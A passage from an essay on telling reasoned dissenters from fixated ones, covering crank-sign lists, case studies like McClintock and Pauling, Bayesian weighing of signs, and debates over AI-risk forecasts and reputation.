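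Marcus did find someone to bet with in December 2024, when Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The list included versions of the film, novel, code and proof tasks, along with writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. If AI manages eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000. On its terms alone, Marcus's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks AI has more than a 9% chance of falling short, so we can infer very little from it about how confident he was. Brundage needed to be about 91% sure that AI would succeed for his side to be worth taking.

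Marcus has done better over short periods. He predicted that 2024 would bring several models about as good as GPT-4, price wars, no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no robust fix for models' tendency to invent facts. Most of that held up. Several companies matched GPT-4, prices fell sharply, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. He also predicted no massive advance, which is more debatable, because late 2024 brought the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and these led to the Olympiad result.

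These successes deserve some credit, but several were forecasts that a year would pass without dramatic change. That is close to the no-change rule, which individual forecasters in the tournament couldn't beat either. The rule works well for a year at a time but badly over a decade of fast change in the technology. Yudkowsky's early forecasts had the opposite weakness, since he expected enormous change far too soon.

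Yann LeCun made a bolder claim in January 2022, when he told Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering that question correctly within about a year. Critics have an advantage with a forecast of "never", because events can refute it but can't confirm it. His 2024 forecast that human-level AI was at least a decade away is still unresolved.

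In September 2026, Marcus denied that AI will kill everyone by 2030, which is a forecast with a deadline. Suppose people are still here in 2031. Someone who gave extinction a 10% chance gave 90% to what happened, and Marcus gave it nearly 100%. The likelihood ratio in Marcus's favor would be about 1.1, which is hardly worth recording. It would be about 10 if the other forecaster had been 90% sure of extinction by 2030.

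## The published lists of crank signs

Many people have no track record that an outsider can check, and scientists who receive theories from strangers need a quicker way to decide which to read. Several scientists have published lists of signs that someone is a crank. The signs concern a person's manner, their standing among colleagues, or how they treat evidence. Manner and standing are the easiest to observe, but both can mislead badly, especially in a young field.

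### Who wrote the lists, and for whom

In the early 1950s, Martin Gardner drew up an influential list of crank signs to put the public on guard against pseudoscience. Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* (2002) quotes it at length. Gardner thought the most important sign was that cranks work almost entirely alone. The second was a tendency to paranoia, which took five forms. The crank thinks he is a genius, considers his colleagues blockheads, believes they persecute him, attacks the greatest scientists and the best-established theories, and writes in jargon that he has partly made up. Gardner placed theories that lacked enough data in a middle ground rather than calling them crankery. His example was the expanding universe, which physicists now accept.

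The physicist Sean Carroll's 2007 post *The Alternative-Science Respectability Checklist*, on the blog Preposterous Universe, gives mocking but usable advice directly to outsiders who think they have overturned physics. Carroll tells them to learn what the field already knows, answer the main objections to their claim, and present it so clearly that anyone could test it without their help. He imagines a paper that does away with dark matter but conflicts with a standard method of calculation. A cosmologist would look in the introduction for a paragraph explaining why the method does not apply, and would throw the paper away if there was none.

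Gerard 't Hooft, another physicist, worried that beginning students were finding fringe papers online and mistaking them for real physics. In *The importance of recognising fringe science* (2017), he warns them about papers that accuse mainstream scientists of conspiring to protect their salaries, or that attack accepted theories at length without offering a quantitative replacement. He also counts it against authors if no professional journal has published them.

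In *The epistemology of scientific crackpottery*, a 2014 interview from Brandeis University, the biochemist Chris Miller distinguishes crackpots from the rebels who turn out to be important. He says both are heretics, but crackpots become attached to a contrarian idea and can't let it go as the evidence against it grows.

Sociologists have approached the question from the perspective of funders and policymakers, who have to decide which dissenters to take seriously. *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2016) draws on interviews with fringe physicists and visits to their conferences. It describes a tension in mainstream science between individual originality and the authority of shared beliefs, and lists six characteristics that set fringe activities apart from mainstream science.

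| Characteristic | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Past its sell-by date | Scientists lost interest in the claim without decisively refuting it | Parapsychology |
| Pathological individualism | Members prize their own originality and accept no authority to balance it | The Natural Philosophy Alliance, a society of dissident physicists |
| Primarily oppositional | The main aim is to attack mainstream science | Groups devoted to refuting relativity |
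| Revolutionary intent | Members want to change what counts as science or as evidence | Creationism |
| Counterfeit or norm-violating | The work imitates science or breaks its rules | Research that tobacco companies bought to create doubt |
| Oblique orientation | The work is not really addressed to scientists | Astrology |

These characteristics describe institutions, so they are a poor guide to individuals. The mathematician Grigori Perelman posted online the missing steps in the proof of a famous conjecture and never submitted them for peer review. Collins and colleagues call this extreme but not pathological individualism, because Perelman was one person working within a discipline that later checked the proof.

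### Miller's heroes and crackpots

Four of Miller's cases show how hard it can be to apply such signs before the outcome is known. He describes them in a longer interview, Brandeis University's *An Epistemology of Scientific Crackpottery*.

Miller did his doctorate in Gilbert Ling's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. Ling was sure that cell membranes did not exist, and had another explanation for everything biologists attributed to them. Miller had trained as a physicist and found this appealing until he learned some biology. According to Miller, Ling still insisted in his nineties that other scientists knew he was right but had too much invested in their own work to admit it. Miller is not a neutral witness, because the two men fell out so badly that Ling did not attend Miller's thesis defence.

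Linus Pauling, arguably the greatest chemist of the twentieth century, became convinced that vitamin C could prevent colds, although many double-blind trials found no effect. He later promoted it as a cure for cancer, heart disease and AIDS.

Barbara McClintock, a plant geneticist, published evidence in 1950 that genes can move from one place to another. Miller says the reception was so hostile that she stopped publishing on the subject in 1953, though she kept working on it. Recognition began in the mid-1960s, and she eventually won a Nobel Prize.

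Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers when nearly everyone blamed anxiety or excess acid. Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium, developed severe stomach inflammation within a week, and cured himself with antibiotics. He and Warren later won a Nobel Prize.

Several popular signs would have misclassified these four people at the time. Pauling had the highest standing of the four. McClintock had stopped publishing on her theory, while Ling ran a university laboratory and wrote books, so she might have looked more like Gardner's hermit than he did. All four were stubborn, and Marshall, who drank bacteria to prove his point, could easily have seemed more unbalanced than Pauling, who recommended vitamins.

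The clearest difference visible at the time was in how Marshall and Pauling treated tests. Marshall's experiment could have gone against him, because he might have stayed well. It was a small test, with one subject who did not develop an ulcer, but he risked embarrassment by running it. Pauling kept his opinion despite the results of many careful trials.

Miller also points to the stories crackpots tell about themselves. Many of Ling's books have "revolution" in the title, and Peter Duesberg, a virologist who denies that HIV causes AIDS, has invoked Galileo. Miller says heroes talk about the scientific problem and never show this kind of delusional certainty. People could have observed this difference at the time too, but it is a weaker sign because Miller chose his heroes already knowing that they had turned out to be right.

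Other differences appeared only later. Miller says that Ling failed to move his field forward, but in 1955 the same seemed true of McClintock.

The Justice's *Biochemistry professor lectures on scientific "crackpottery"* (2014) reports Miller telling an audience that a hero only has to be willing to amend beliefs as new information comes in, which is close to what makes a position reasoned. That definition would cover a scientist who proposed a bold theory, saw it fail, and gave it up, but the heroes Miller names in the interviews all turned out to be right. Scientists who abandon failed theories rarely become famous, so lists based on famous cases make it look as though reasonable dissenters are usually vindicated.

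### Why manner misleads

Gardner's five forms of paranoia, like the comparison with Galileo, describe a person's manner. Manner can reflect temperament, but it can also result from how others have treated the person. Someone who complains that colleagues laugh at their work may be describing what happened, as McClintock could have done. Years of being ignored could make a reasonable person bitter, and by then an observer can't easily tell whether the bitterness or the rejection came first.

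Some of these signs also apply to anyone with a new idea. Anyone whose theory contradicts relativity has to attack Einstein, whether the theory is brilliant or hopeless. Skepticblog's *Martin Gardner's Signs of a Crank* warns readers against scientists who invent a name for their own science. It concedes that somebody has to name every new science, but argues that crank theories with made-up names far outnumber real sciences. That is a fair reason to doubt a theory picked at random, but it helps less in judging a field that several research groups have already joined.

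Judging people by their manner can also miss cranks, because cranks can write calmly and use standard terms. Collins and colleagues found that most of the papers they examined from the physics fringe looked like ordinary physics papers. 't Hooft says that some fringe authors seem amazingly intelligent and hide the weaknesses of their theories very well.

### Why standing misleads

Isolation was Gardner's main sign, but many fringe physicists today aren't isolated. In 2014 a database of dissident scientists listed 2,290 people. They hold conferences, edit journals and give one another medals. At least nine of the 23 speakers listed for one of their conferences that year had doctoral-level degrees in physics or a related subject. An outsider who checked only for colleagues, publications and qualifications could mistake some of these people for mainstream scientists.

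Physicists rely heavily on researchers' standing. Most physics papers first appear on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review. New authors may need a sponsor who already posts there, and moderators send some papers to a "general physics" section that insiders know to take less seriously. When Collins and colleagues wrote, that section received about 30 papers a month and the specialist sections about 3,500. arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, told them that the site's community consists of people its organisers know and respect, and others whom those people recommend.

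This works reasonably well in physics because the people making the recommendations have mastered a large body of tested theory. But a subject's standing can change while the arguments stay much the same. For a long time physicists did not consider the foundations of quantum theory a respectable subject, and journals wrongly dismissed some of David Bohm's work. The subject has since become fashionable, with large research groups at several British universities, and some of the early work proved valuable to quantum computing. A student who relied on journals to identify cranks would have reached different conclusions about similar work in 1975 and 2015.

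Standing is even less useful in a young field, which may have no leading journal, no degree course and no agreed group of reviewers. Nearly everyone in it is unpublished by the usual standards, works with a few like-minded people, and uses terms that outsiders haven't heard. Reviewers come from neighbouring fields and may reject a paper for being outside their subject.

AI risk was once in this position. In *Calling Attention to Elephants* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price recalls that it was a fringe topic in 2011, the year before he helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. When he arranged for Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, to lecture on AI risk in Cambridge in 2012, some of the hosts worried that the topic was too "way out". Alan Turing had raised the basic idea in the early 1950s, so novelty does not explain its poor reputation in 2012.

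People can also mistakenly count the same evidence twice. Someone might give a theory low credence because most experts reject it, then lower that credence again because journals won't publish it. But the journals' referees are some of the same experts, so their decision may add very little evidence.

Carroll's demands are mostly about how people treat evidence, as is 't Hooft's complaint about theories that offer no numbers. A person with no job, no friends in the field and an unbearable manner can still answer the main objection to their theory. Signs based on how people treat evidence take more work to check, because the reader has to know the main objection.

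### Combining several signs

Even an imperfect sign carries some information, and several together can carry a good deal. Suppose 1,000 people dissent from a well-established theory, and 50 of them hold reasoned positions while 950 are fixated. One sign, such as claiming to be a persecuted genius, appears in 80% of the fixated and 30% of the reasoned. A second sign appears at the same rates and is independent of the first, meaning that within each group, people with one sign are no more or less likely to have the other.

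| | Fixated | Reasoned | Share who are reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dissenters | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Show the first sign | 760 | 15 | 2% |
| Lack the first sign | 190 | 35 | 16% |
| Lack both signs | 38 | 24.5 | 39% |
| Show both signs | 608 | 4.5 | 0.7% |

The sign is absent in 70% of reasoned people and 20% of fixated ones, so each absence multiplies by 3.5 the odds that a dissenter is reasoned. Those odds start at 1 to 19, rise to 3.5 to 19 after one absence, and reach 12.25 to 19 after two, a probability of about 39%. A dissenter who passes both tests is still more likely than not to be fixated, because fixated dissenters outnumber reasoned ones 19 to 1 to begin with.

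The calculation depends heavily on the signs being independent, and many of the signs on Gardner's list are not. Rejection by journals can leave a person isolated, and either rejection or isolation can lead to complaints of persecution. If the two signs always appeared together, the absence of the second would add no information, and the probability would stay at 16%. A reader who ticks off seven related signs may have only one or two independent pieces of evidence.

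A scientist who uses the signs as a filter, reading only the dissenters with neither sign, has about 62 people to consider instead of 1,000. This saves a lot of time, but it also excludes about half of the 50 reasoned dissenters. The loss matters less if several people hold the same idea, since one of them may pass the filter.

The error rates in this example are invented, and none of the lists gives measured ones. Error rates also vary between fields. If a field is so new that 80% of its reasoned members are unpublished, the same share as its cranks, being unpublished has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help the reader distinguish the two groups.

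### When leading researchers are on both sides

The starting share of 5% might suit the mail that a well-known physicist receives, which comes mostly from strangers who reject a theory that almost every expert accepts. Carroll argues for paying little attention to them because real Einsteins come along about once a century, while crackpots are far too common.

The same starting share of one in twenty would be far too low for AI risk, where leading researchers disagree with one another. Many of them have spent decades testing ideas against evidence and changing their minds about technical questions, which makes them more likely to reason well about catastrophe but, as Pauling's case shows, doesn't guarantee it. There is also no settled theory for either side to dissent from.

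Suppose instead that half of the people on each side hold reasoned positions. With the same error rates, someone who lacks the first sign has a 78% chance of holding a reasoned position, and someone who lacks both has a 92% chance. Someone who shows the first sign still has a 27% chance, compared with 2% in the earlier example. An arrogant remark that would be a good reason to ignore a stranger with a perpetual motion machine is therefore a much weaker reason to ignore an established researcher.

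The higher figure does not automatically apply to everyone who agrees with a leading researcher, since many of them may only be repeating the conclusion. It also concerns whether a person's position is reasoned, not whether it is correct.

### Price on ridicule

Ridicule can discourage people from finding out whether an unlikely danger is real. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), Price calls this a reputation trap. His example is cold fusion. In 1989, two chemists claimed that nuclear reactions could produce useful heat at around room temperature. Most attempts to repeat their results failed, and the subject became known as bad science. Anyone who took it seriously afterwards risked looking foolish, so few respectable scientists examined later results, and their absence became another reason to ignore the subject.

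Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024) applies a similar argument to AI. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price criticises a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* for dismissing talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and treats this as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten humanity. Even 0.01%, the ceiling that LeCun has put on the risk, is a thousand times higher. On this view, people who dismiss the danger need far stronger evidence than people who only want it studied.

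Some experiments support the claim that people keep quiet to protect their reputations. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, report ten studies with 5,342 participants, including AI researchers and local policymakers. People were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large disasters because they expected blame if nothing happened. In one study, participants imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus. Their willingness to warn averaged 4.6 on a seven-point scale if the public would know their names and 5.3 if it would not. This is a modest difference in an imaginary situation, and it concerns warnings rather than research, but it suggests that the public misses some warnings that people would have given anonymously.

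One reply to Price is that attention is limited. Carroll says that scientists who gave every hypothesis equal attention would never do anything else. Price accepts that far more fringe proposals have failed than succeeded, and he is not sure how to escape the reputation trap without also giving a hearing to a great many bad ideas. His own example illustrates the problem. In 2015 he was impressed by the apparent progress of Andrea Rossi, an engineer who claimed to have built a cold fusion reactor. By 2017 Rossi's backers had refused to pay him an $89 million success fee, and a demonstration that Price attended in Stockholm did not inspire much confidence. A Google-funded research programme, already under way in 2015 but made public only in 2019, had mainly negative results, though Price credits it with making cold fusion respectable to study.

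Another reply is that most alarms are false. Hansen and Tickner tested a version of this claim for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 cases in which critics said that governments had overreacted to a health or environmental risk. Only four met their definition of a false alarm, including the American response to swine flu in 1976. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled.

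These figures do not show that most alarms are true. The definition required regulators to have acted, so it excluded the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, which caused great public fear but no regulation. The sample also contained only alleged false alarms, so it can't show how common false alarms are among all alarms. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to the original analysis of these cases because it labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. So the study is better evidence that people misuse the term "false alarm" than that false alarms are rare.

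A high rate of false alarms would not be a decisive objection anyway. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* points out that if losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one attack. But a reader replied that each alarm also burdens the shepherd's neighbours, who have less to lose. If an attack is only ten times as bad for them as a wasted trip, they will stop coming when the rate of false alarms is still far below what the shepherd should accept.

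Price faces a similar objection about tiny probabilities. If a large enough disaster justified any precaution, however unlikely the disaster, anyone could block any project by inventing one. He answers that experts give an AI disaster a probability that is far from tiny, and that these experts are not fringe figures, citing Stuart Russell, who delivered the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. This answer is reasonable today, but it relies on a respectability that AI risk lacked in 2011, when Price thinks people were already wrong to ignore it.

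His argument is most convincing for cheap first steps, such as having a few researchers study an unlikely disaster, even if the person who first warned of it has every sign on Gardner's list. The argument is weaker when the proposed response is expensive, because a precaution can do harm. The 1976 swine flu programme was meant to stop an epidemic that never came, and it caused some deaths and took resources away from other health risks.

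## Signs in how a person handles evidence

A fixation can show in which objections someone has addressed over several years of writing, what evidence they said they would accept, and how they explained being wrong. These signs bear more directly on whether a position is reasoned than the person's manner or standing does, though a reasonable person can still fail any one of the tests below.

### What the person does after adopting a view

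The philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend suggested in *Realism and Instrumentalism* (1964) that cranks differ from respectable thinkers in the research they do after adopting a theory, not in the theory's content. A crank keeps defending the idea in its "original, undeveloped, metaphysical form" and refuses to test it on cases that seem to favour the other side, or even to admit that those cases pose a problem, whereas a respectable thinker learns what the difficulties are and works on them.

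Charles Darwin passes this test easily. He thought that each species had arisen in one place and spread from there, so plants on remote islands were a problem for his theory, and his opponents could say that God had created them where they grew. Darwin soaked seeds in salt water to find out whether they could survive an ocean crossing. If few had survived, his theory would have looked weaker. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he reported that 64 of 87 kinds germinated after 28 days.

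A reader can list the two or three facts that critics mention most often, then look for them in the person's work. Someone who has held a view for twenty years should have more to say about those facts now than at the start.

The amount of work a person has put into a theory can mislead, though. Physics World's *Crackpots and consequences*, a review of a book by Margaret Wertheim, describes Jim Carter, an inventor who has spent more than fifty years developing his own theory of atoms. The theory is unusually coherent for an outsider's, and one of Carter's ideas makes a testable prediction, but the test would require a space mission. Feyerabend would ask what Carter has done about the many measurements that ordinary physics already explains. A person can add to a theory for fifty years without accounting for those measurements, and a prediction that nobody can check yet puts the theory at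 little risk of being refuted.

The test can also be unfair to people who have no time or money for research. For them, reading other people's work on the hard cases is enough.

By 1970, Feyerabend held that only hindsight can distinguish a charlatan from a revolutionary, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*. This may still be consistent with his earlier remark, because an observer can see now whether someone is working on the difficulties but has to wait to see whether the work succeeds.

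### Predicting new facts or absorbing old ones

Imre Lakatos thought that scientists also protect their theories, and are often right to. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he described a research programme as a series of theories with a shared "hard core" that researchers do not give up. When a prediction fails, they adjust other assumptions instead. A programme is progressive if these adjustments lead to surprising new predictions, some of which come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only accommodate known facts.

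Two episodes in astronomy show the difference. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated where to look, and in September 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the spot. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit the theory, Le Verrier tried the same solution and proposed a planet closer to the Sun, called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

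Le Verrier was reasonable in proposing both Neptune and Vulcan, because each proposal gave other astronomers something to look for. Someone who responded to every failed search by claiming that Vulcan was smaller or darker than previously thought would have been protecting the idea from being disproved.

In his 1973 radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos used Marxism as his example of a degenerating programme. Marxists had predicted that workers would become poorer in absolute terms and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society. Neither happened, and Lakatos complained that Marxists invented all their explanations after the event.

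The main objection is that a programme can stagnate and then recover. A strict judge in 1900 might have dismissed the kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat as the motion of atoms, a few years before Einstein used it to predict the random jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicists David Bohm and Jean-Pierre Vigier cited this example in the 1950s to answer critics who called their own theory ad hoc. They pointed out that the kinetic theory had also relied on unseen things, in its case atoms, until Einstein's prediction.

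Feyerabend used such cases against Lakatos. He argued that a rule for abandoning degenerating programmes has no force without a time limit, but that any limit would be arbitrary because the programme might recover the following year. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend* presents the objection as a dilemma. Either Lakatos's method depends on unsupported value judgements about what good science is, or it is reasonable only because it forbids nothing.

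Lakatos replied that people may stay with a struggling programme if they admit how it is doing. He wrote that it is rational to play a risky game and that "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". This is little help in deciding which programme to fund, but it is useful for judging a person. In 1900, a physicist could reasonably have stuck with the kinetic theory while admitting that it was in trouble, but denying the trouble would have been a bad sign.

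### Saying in advance what would change your mind

Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that people should decide beforehand which observations would refute a theory. Once a result is known, a clever person can nearly always reconcile it with what they already believed.

Anthony Watts, who runs a popular blog critical of mainstream climate science, had argued that badly placed weather stations exaggerated global warming. In March 2011 he promised to accept whatever a new Berkeley study of temperature records found, even if it proved him wrong. That October, the researchers reported that the warming was real and that badly placed stations made little difference. Watts rejected the result, objecting that they had analysed sixty years of data instead of thirty and had publicised their findings before peer review.

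Richard Muller, the physicist who led the study, had also doubted earlier work on warming. He accepted the result, and in 2012 he wrote that people were causing almost all of the warming.

Watts's objections might have been fair, but he raised them after he saw the answer. A promise is more useful if the person specifies the method as well as the result, and how much their credence will change. Paul Christiano did most of this in his Olympiad wager when he wrote down the probabilities he would adopt if he lost.

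A person can easily pass this test dishonestly by naming something that will never happen. For example, he might say he would give up his theory if every physicist in the world signed a letter against it. The result he names should have a reasonable chance of arriving within a few years.

Asking what evidence would make a person give up their view can also be too strict a test. Lakatos pointed out that scientists do not abandon a theory just because a fact contradicts it, and a follower of Newton could hardly have named one observation that would have made them abandon Newton's theory. It is fairer to ask what would lower a person's confidence from 90% to 70%.

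Having changed one's mind is better evidence than any promise to do so. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald campaigned against the existence of atoms for years, but he accepted them in print within about four years of Einstein's prediction about jiggling particles. Ernst Mach, the other famous doubter, seems never to have been fully persuaded.

### Measuring rigidity

Psychologists have tried to measure how readily people change their minds, often to find out whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who disagreed about the answer, including Philip Tetlock. They listed 44 measures of rigidity from earlier research and threw out any that at least one of them thought flawed. The only measure left was how far people shift their beliefs towards new evidence.

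They used it in two studies of 6,181 Americans in 2022. Participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read a short report of research supporting each one, and then rated the statements again. Each statement had a counterpart that favoured the other side. For example, some people read that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and others read that state economies do better under Republican governors.

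| Result | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| People who moved towards the evidence, by topic | 58–68% | 54–67% |
| People who did not move | 11–24% | 22–35% |
| People who moved away from it | 18–25% | 11–17% |
| Average movement, liberals | 20.4 points | 14.7 points |
| Average movement, conservatives | 17.7 points | 12.8 points |

Most people's views moved in the right direction, and politics made little difference. When Bowes and colleagues combined the studies, people with more extreme politics moved slightly less, by 1.0 to 1.5 points for each standard deviation of extremity. An extreme opinion is therefore a poor reason to assume that someone is rigid, at least among ordinary citizens.

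Only about a quarter of the variation in movement came from differences between people. Much of the rest came from random error and from differences in how the same person responded to different statements. Someone who is flexible about the economy may be rigid about immigration, so it is best to judge people by how they handle evidence on the question in dispute.

This measure has a serious weakness as a test of reasonableness because it counts a bigger change as less rigid, regardless of how much change the evidence justified. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points, while someone who rises by 40 after reading one blog post may be gullible. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

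The researchers chose not to agree in advance on how large a difference would count as meaningful. Afterwards they agreed on how large the differences were, but acknowledged that supporters of rival theories could each see the same numbers as reasonably strong support for their own theory. To their credit, they also wrote that they might need to update their beliefs.

### Explaining a failed forecast

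For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked some of his experts how likely various events were if their own view of politics was correct, and how likely if a rival view was. Their answers implied how much they should change their minds once the outcome was known. The experts gained about as much confidence as they should have when their forecasts succeeded, but lost much less than their answers implied when their forecasts failed.

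Tetlock sorted their reasons for this into seven defences. Any of them can be true, and the table gives a condition under which each is legitimate.

| Defence | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | The original forecast stated the condition |
| An outside shock interfered | The person would also discount a success that depended on a shock |
| It nearly happened | Independent evidence shows how close it came |
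| I was right but early | The original forecast allowed for later dates |
| Nobody can predict such things | The person stops making confident predictions of this kind |
| It was the right mistake to make | The person said beforehand that they were erring on the side of caution |
| Unlikely things sometimes happen | Events that the person calls unlikely do not happen too often |

In Quebec's 1995 referendum, 49.4% of voters chose independence. Someone who had predicted a vote to leave could fairly say that it nearly happened. But a person who had predicted a vote to stay should also admit to being nearly wrong, and people seldom do. The subtitle of a 1998 article by Tetlock describes the usual attitude as "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right".

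Whether "right but early" is a reasonable defense depends on the original forecast. Suppose a woman gives her theory a 50% chance of being true, and says a financial crash within ten years is 90% likely if it is true and 10% likely if it is false. Ten years pass without a crash. The odds on her theory fall from 1:1 to 1:9, so she should now give it a 10% chance. If she had said at the start that a crash in that time was only 30% likely even if the theory was true, she could still give it 44%. But she can't switch to the 30% forecast after publishing the 90% one.

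One excuse means little, but a long series of them is harder to believe. If each of ten excuses independently had an even chance of being sound, the chance that all ten were sound would be about one in a thousand.

### Stating the other side's case

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of understanding in *The Ideological Turing Test* (2011), named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had said that liberals could explain conservatives' beliefs but conservatives couldn't explain liberals'. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. If the readers could only guess, the impostor would get about a sixth of the votes.

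A reader can check how well someone understands the opposing view by showing that person's written account of it to people who hold the view and asking whether they would endorse it.

People who dismiss a strange idea often fail this test, even when they are right to dismiss it. In *Feyerabend, Pluralism, and Parapsychology*, Kidd discusses why Feyerabend defended parapsychology, the study of supposed powers such as telepathy. Kidd finds no written evidence that Feyerabend believed in it. He thinks Feyerabend was showing that scientists who sneered at the subject usually knew nothing about it, and so fell short of their own standards. Piet Hein Hoebens, a Dutch journalist and sceptic, did better when he argued, at a seminar Feyerabend organised in Zurich in 1984, that "strict scientific rigour" was too vague a standard for deciding which research to reject.

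Passing Caplan's test shows that a person has listened, but it is weaker evidence that they could be persuaded. Former believers can often recite a case they now despise, and both camps in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk summarised each other's views well but hardly changed their own. Failing the test is more informative but not decisive, because the other side may disagree among themselves about what their case is, or reject any summary that makes it sound weak.

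### Whether confidence varies

Most large claims depend on several smaller questions, and the evidence is rarely equally good on all of them. Someone who is certain about every one may be getting that confidence from the conclusion rather than from the evidence.

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999), Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon gave students a libel case in which a company blamed its collapse on a message that an investor had posted on an electronic bulletin board. The case raised several questions, such as whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. When the students considered these questions on their own, their answers were largely unrelated. After reaching a verdict, they tended to answer every question in a way that supported it. They were very confident, even though they disagreed about which verdict was right.

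A reader can ask the person how likely each step of the argument is, then compare the combined probability with the person's confidence in the conclusion. If the conclusion depends on five independent steps, someone who gives each step 90% should be only about 59% sure of it. To be 95% sure, they would have to be about 99% sure of each step.

A person's confidence in a conclusion can reasonably differ from their confidence in the steps behind it. If any one of three independent routes would lead to the conclusion, and each has a 60% chance, the conclusion has a 94% chance. A person can also be very sure that something will not happen while being unsure about every step, since five required steps at 25% each give only about a 0.1% chance. Some subjects also deserve uniform confidence. A chemist who is certain of everything in an introductory textbook is probably just well informed. These exceptions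 make the test weak, and people can easily pass it by adding a few doubts for show.

### Why fixation is not a diagnosis

The psychiatric term "overvalued idea" sounds close to fixation. The German neurologist Carl Wernicke introduced it around 1900 for a belief that comes to dominate someone's life without being a delusion. In *Disorders with Overvalued Ideas* (1984), the psychiatrist Peter McKenna applied it to conditions including morbid jealousy, anorexia nervosa, and the pursuit of a grievance through the courts for years. A firm conviction is not a psychiatric category. The table compares overvalued ideas with related states of mind.

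| | How the person experiences the idea | How they respond to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession | As an unwanted thought that keeps coming back | They often recognise that it is excessive and try to resist it |
| Delusion | As plain fact | They do not change it in response to conflicting evidence |
| Overvalued idea | As their own idea, often an understandable one, which takes over their life | They may concede that it could be wrong but keep acting on it |
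| Firm conviction | As an important belief among others | They give reasons and can imagine better ones against it |

These distinctions help explain what "obsessed" and "deluded" mean, but nobody can use them to diagnose an opponent from their essays. A psychiatrist needs to interview the person, learn their history, and find out how the belief affects their life. Even then, specialists can disagree. In 2011 two court-appointed psychiatrists concluded that Anders Breivik, who had murdered 77 people in Norway, had paranoid schizophrenia. The following year a second pair found no psychosis, and the court judged him sane.

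The American Psychiatric Association forbids its members to offer a professional opinion on public figures without examining them and getting their consent. The rule followed an embarrassment in 1964, when a magazine reported that 1,189 psychiatrists considered presidential candidate Barry Goldwater psychologically unfit for office. Goldwater sued the magazine and won.

The definitions also depend partly on what other people believe. The Association's diagnostic manual describes an overvalued idea as one that others in the person's culture or subculture do not ordinarily accept. The same belief could therefore count as overvalued in someone who knows nobody else who holds it, but not in someone with a hundred friends who do.

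A diagnosis of mental illness does not settle whether a person's belief is true. In 1972 Martha Mitchell, whose husband ran President Nixon's re-election campaign, told reporters that people around Nixon were involved in illegal activities. Many dismissed her as mentally ill, but the Watergate investigations showed that she was largely right.

### When a person should barely move

People with good reasons for a belief should not change it much in response to weak evidence. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that particles called neutrinos had travelled 730 kilometres from Geneva to a laboratory in Italy and arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Most physicists remained confident that nothing travels faster than light, because they had a century of evidence for it and a fault in the complicated timing system seemed much more likely. Within months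 the team found a loose optical cable that had distorted the timing.

Someone with a strong prior should change their estimate only slightly in response to modest evidence against it. Suppose one person gives a claim a 99% probability and another gives it 50%. Both learn of a finding that is twice as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. If both update correctly, the first falls to about 98% and the second to about 33%. An observer who looked only at the size of the change might wrongly call the first person stubborn.

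But small changes should add up. After seven independent findings of that strength, the first person should be at about 44%. Someone who dismisses each finding as too weak to matter, and is still at 99% after the seventh, has made a mistake that would be hard to see in any single reply. It is easier to see if one asks what the person's credence was five years ago, what evidence has come in since, and what their credence is today.

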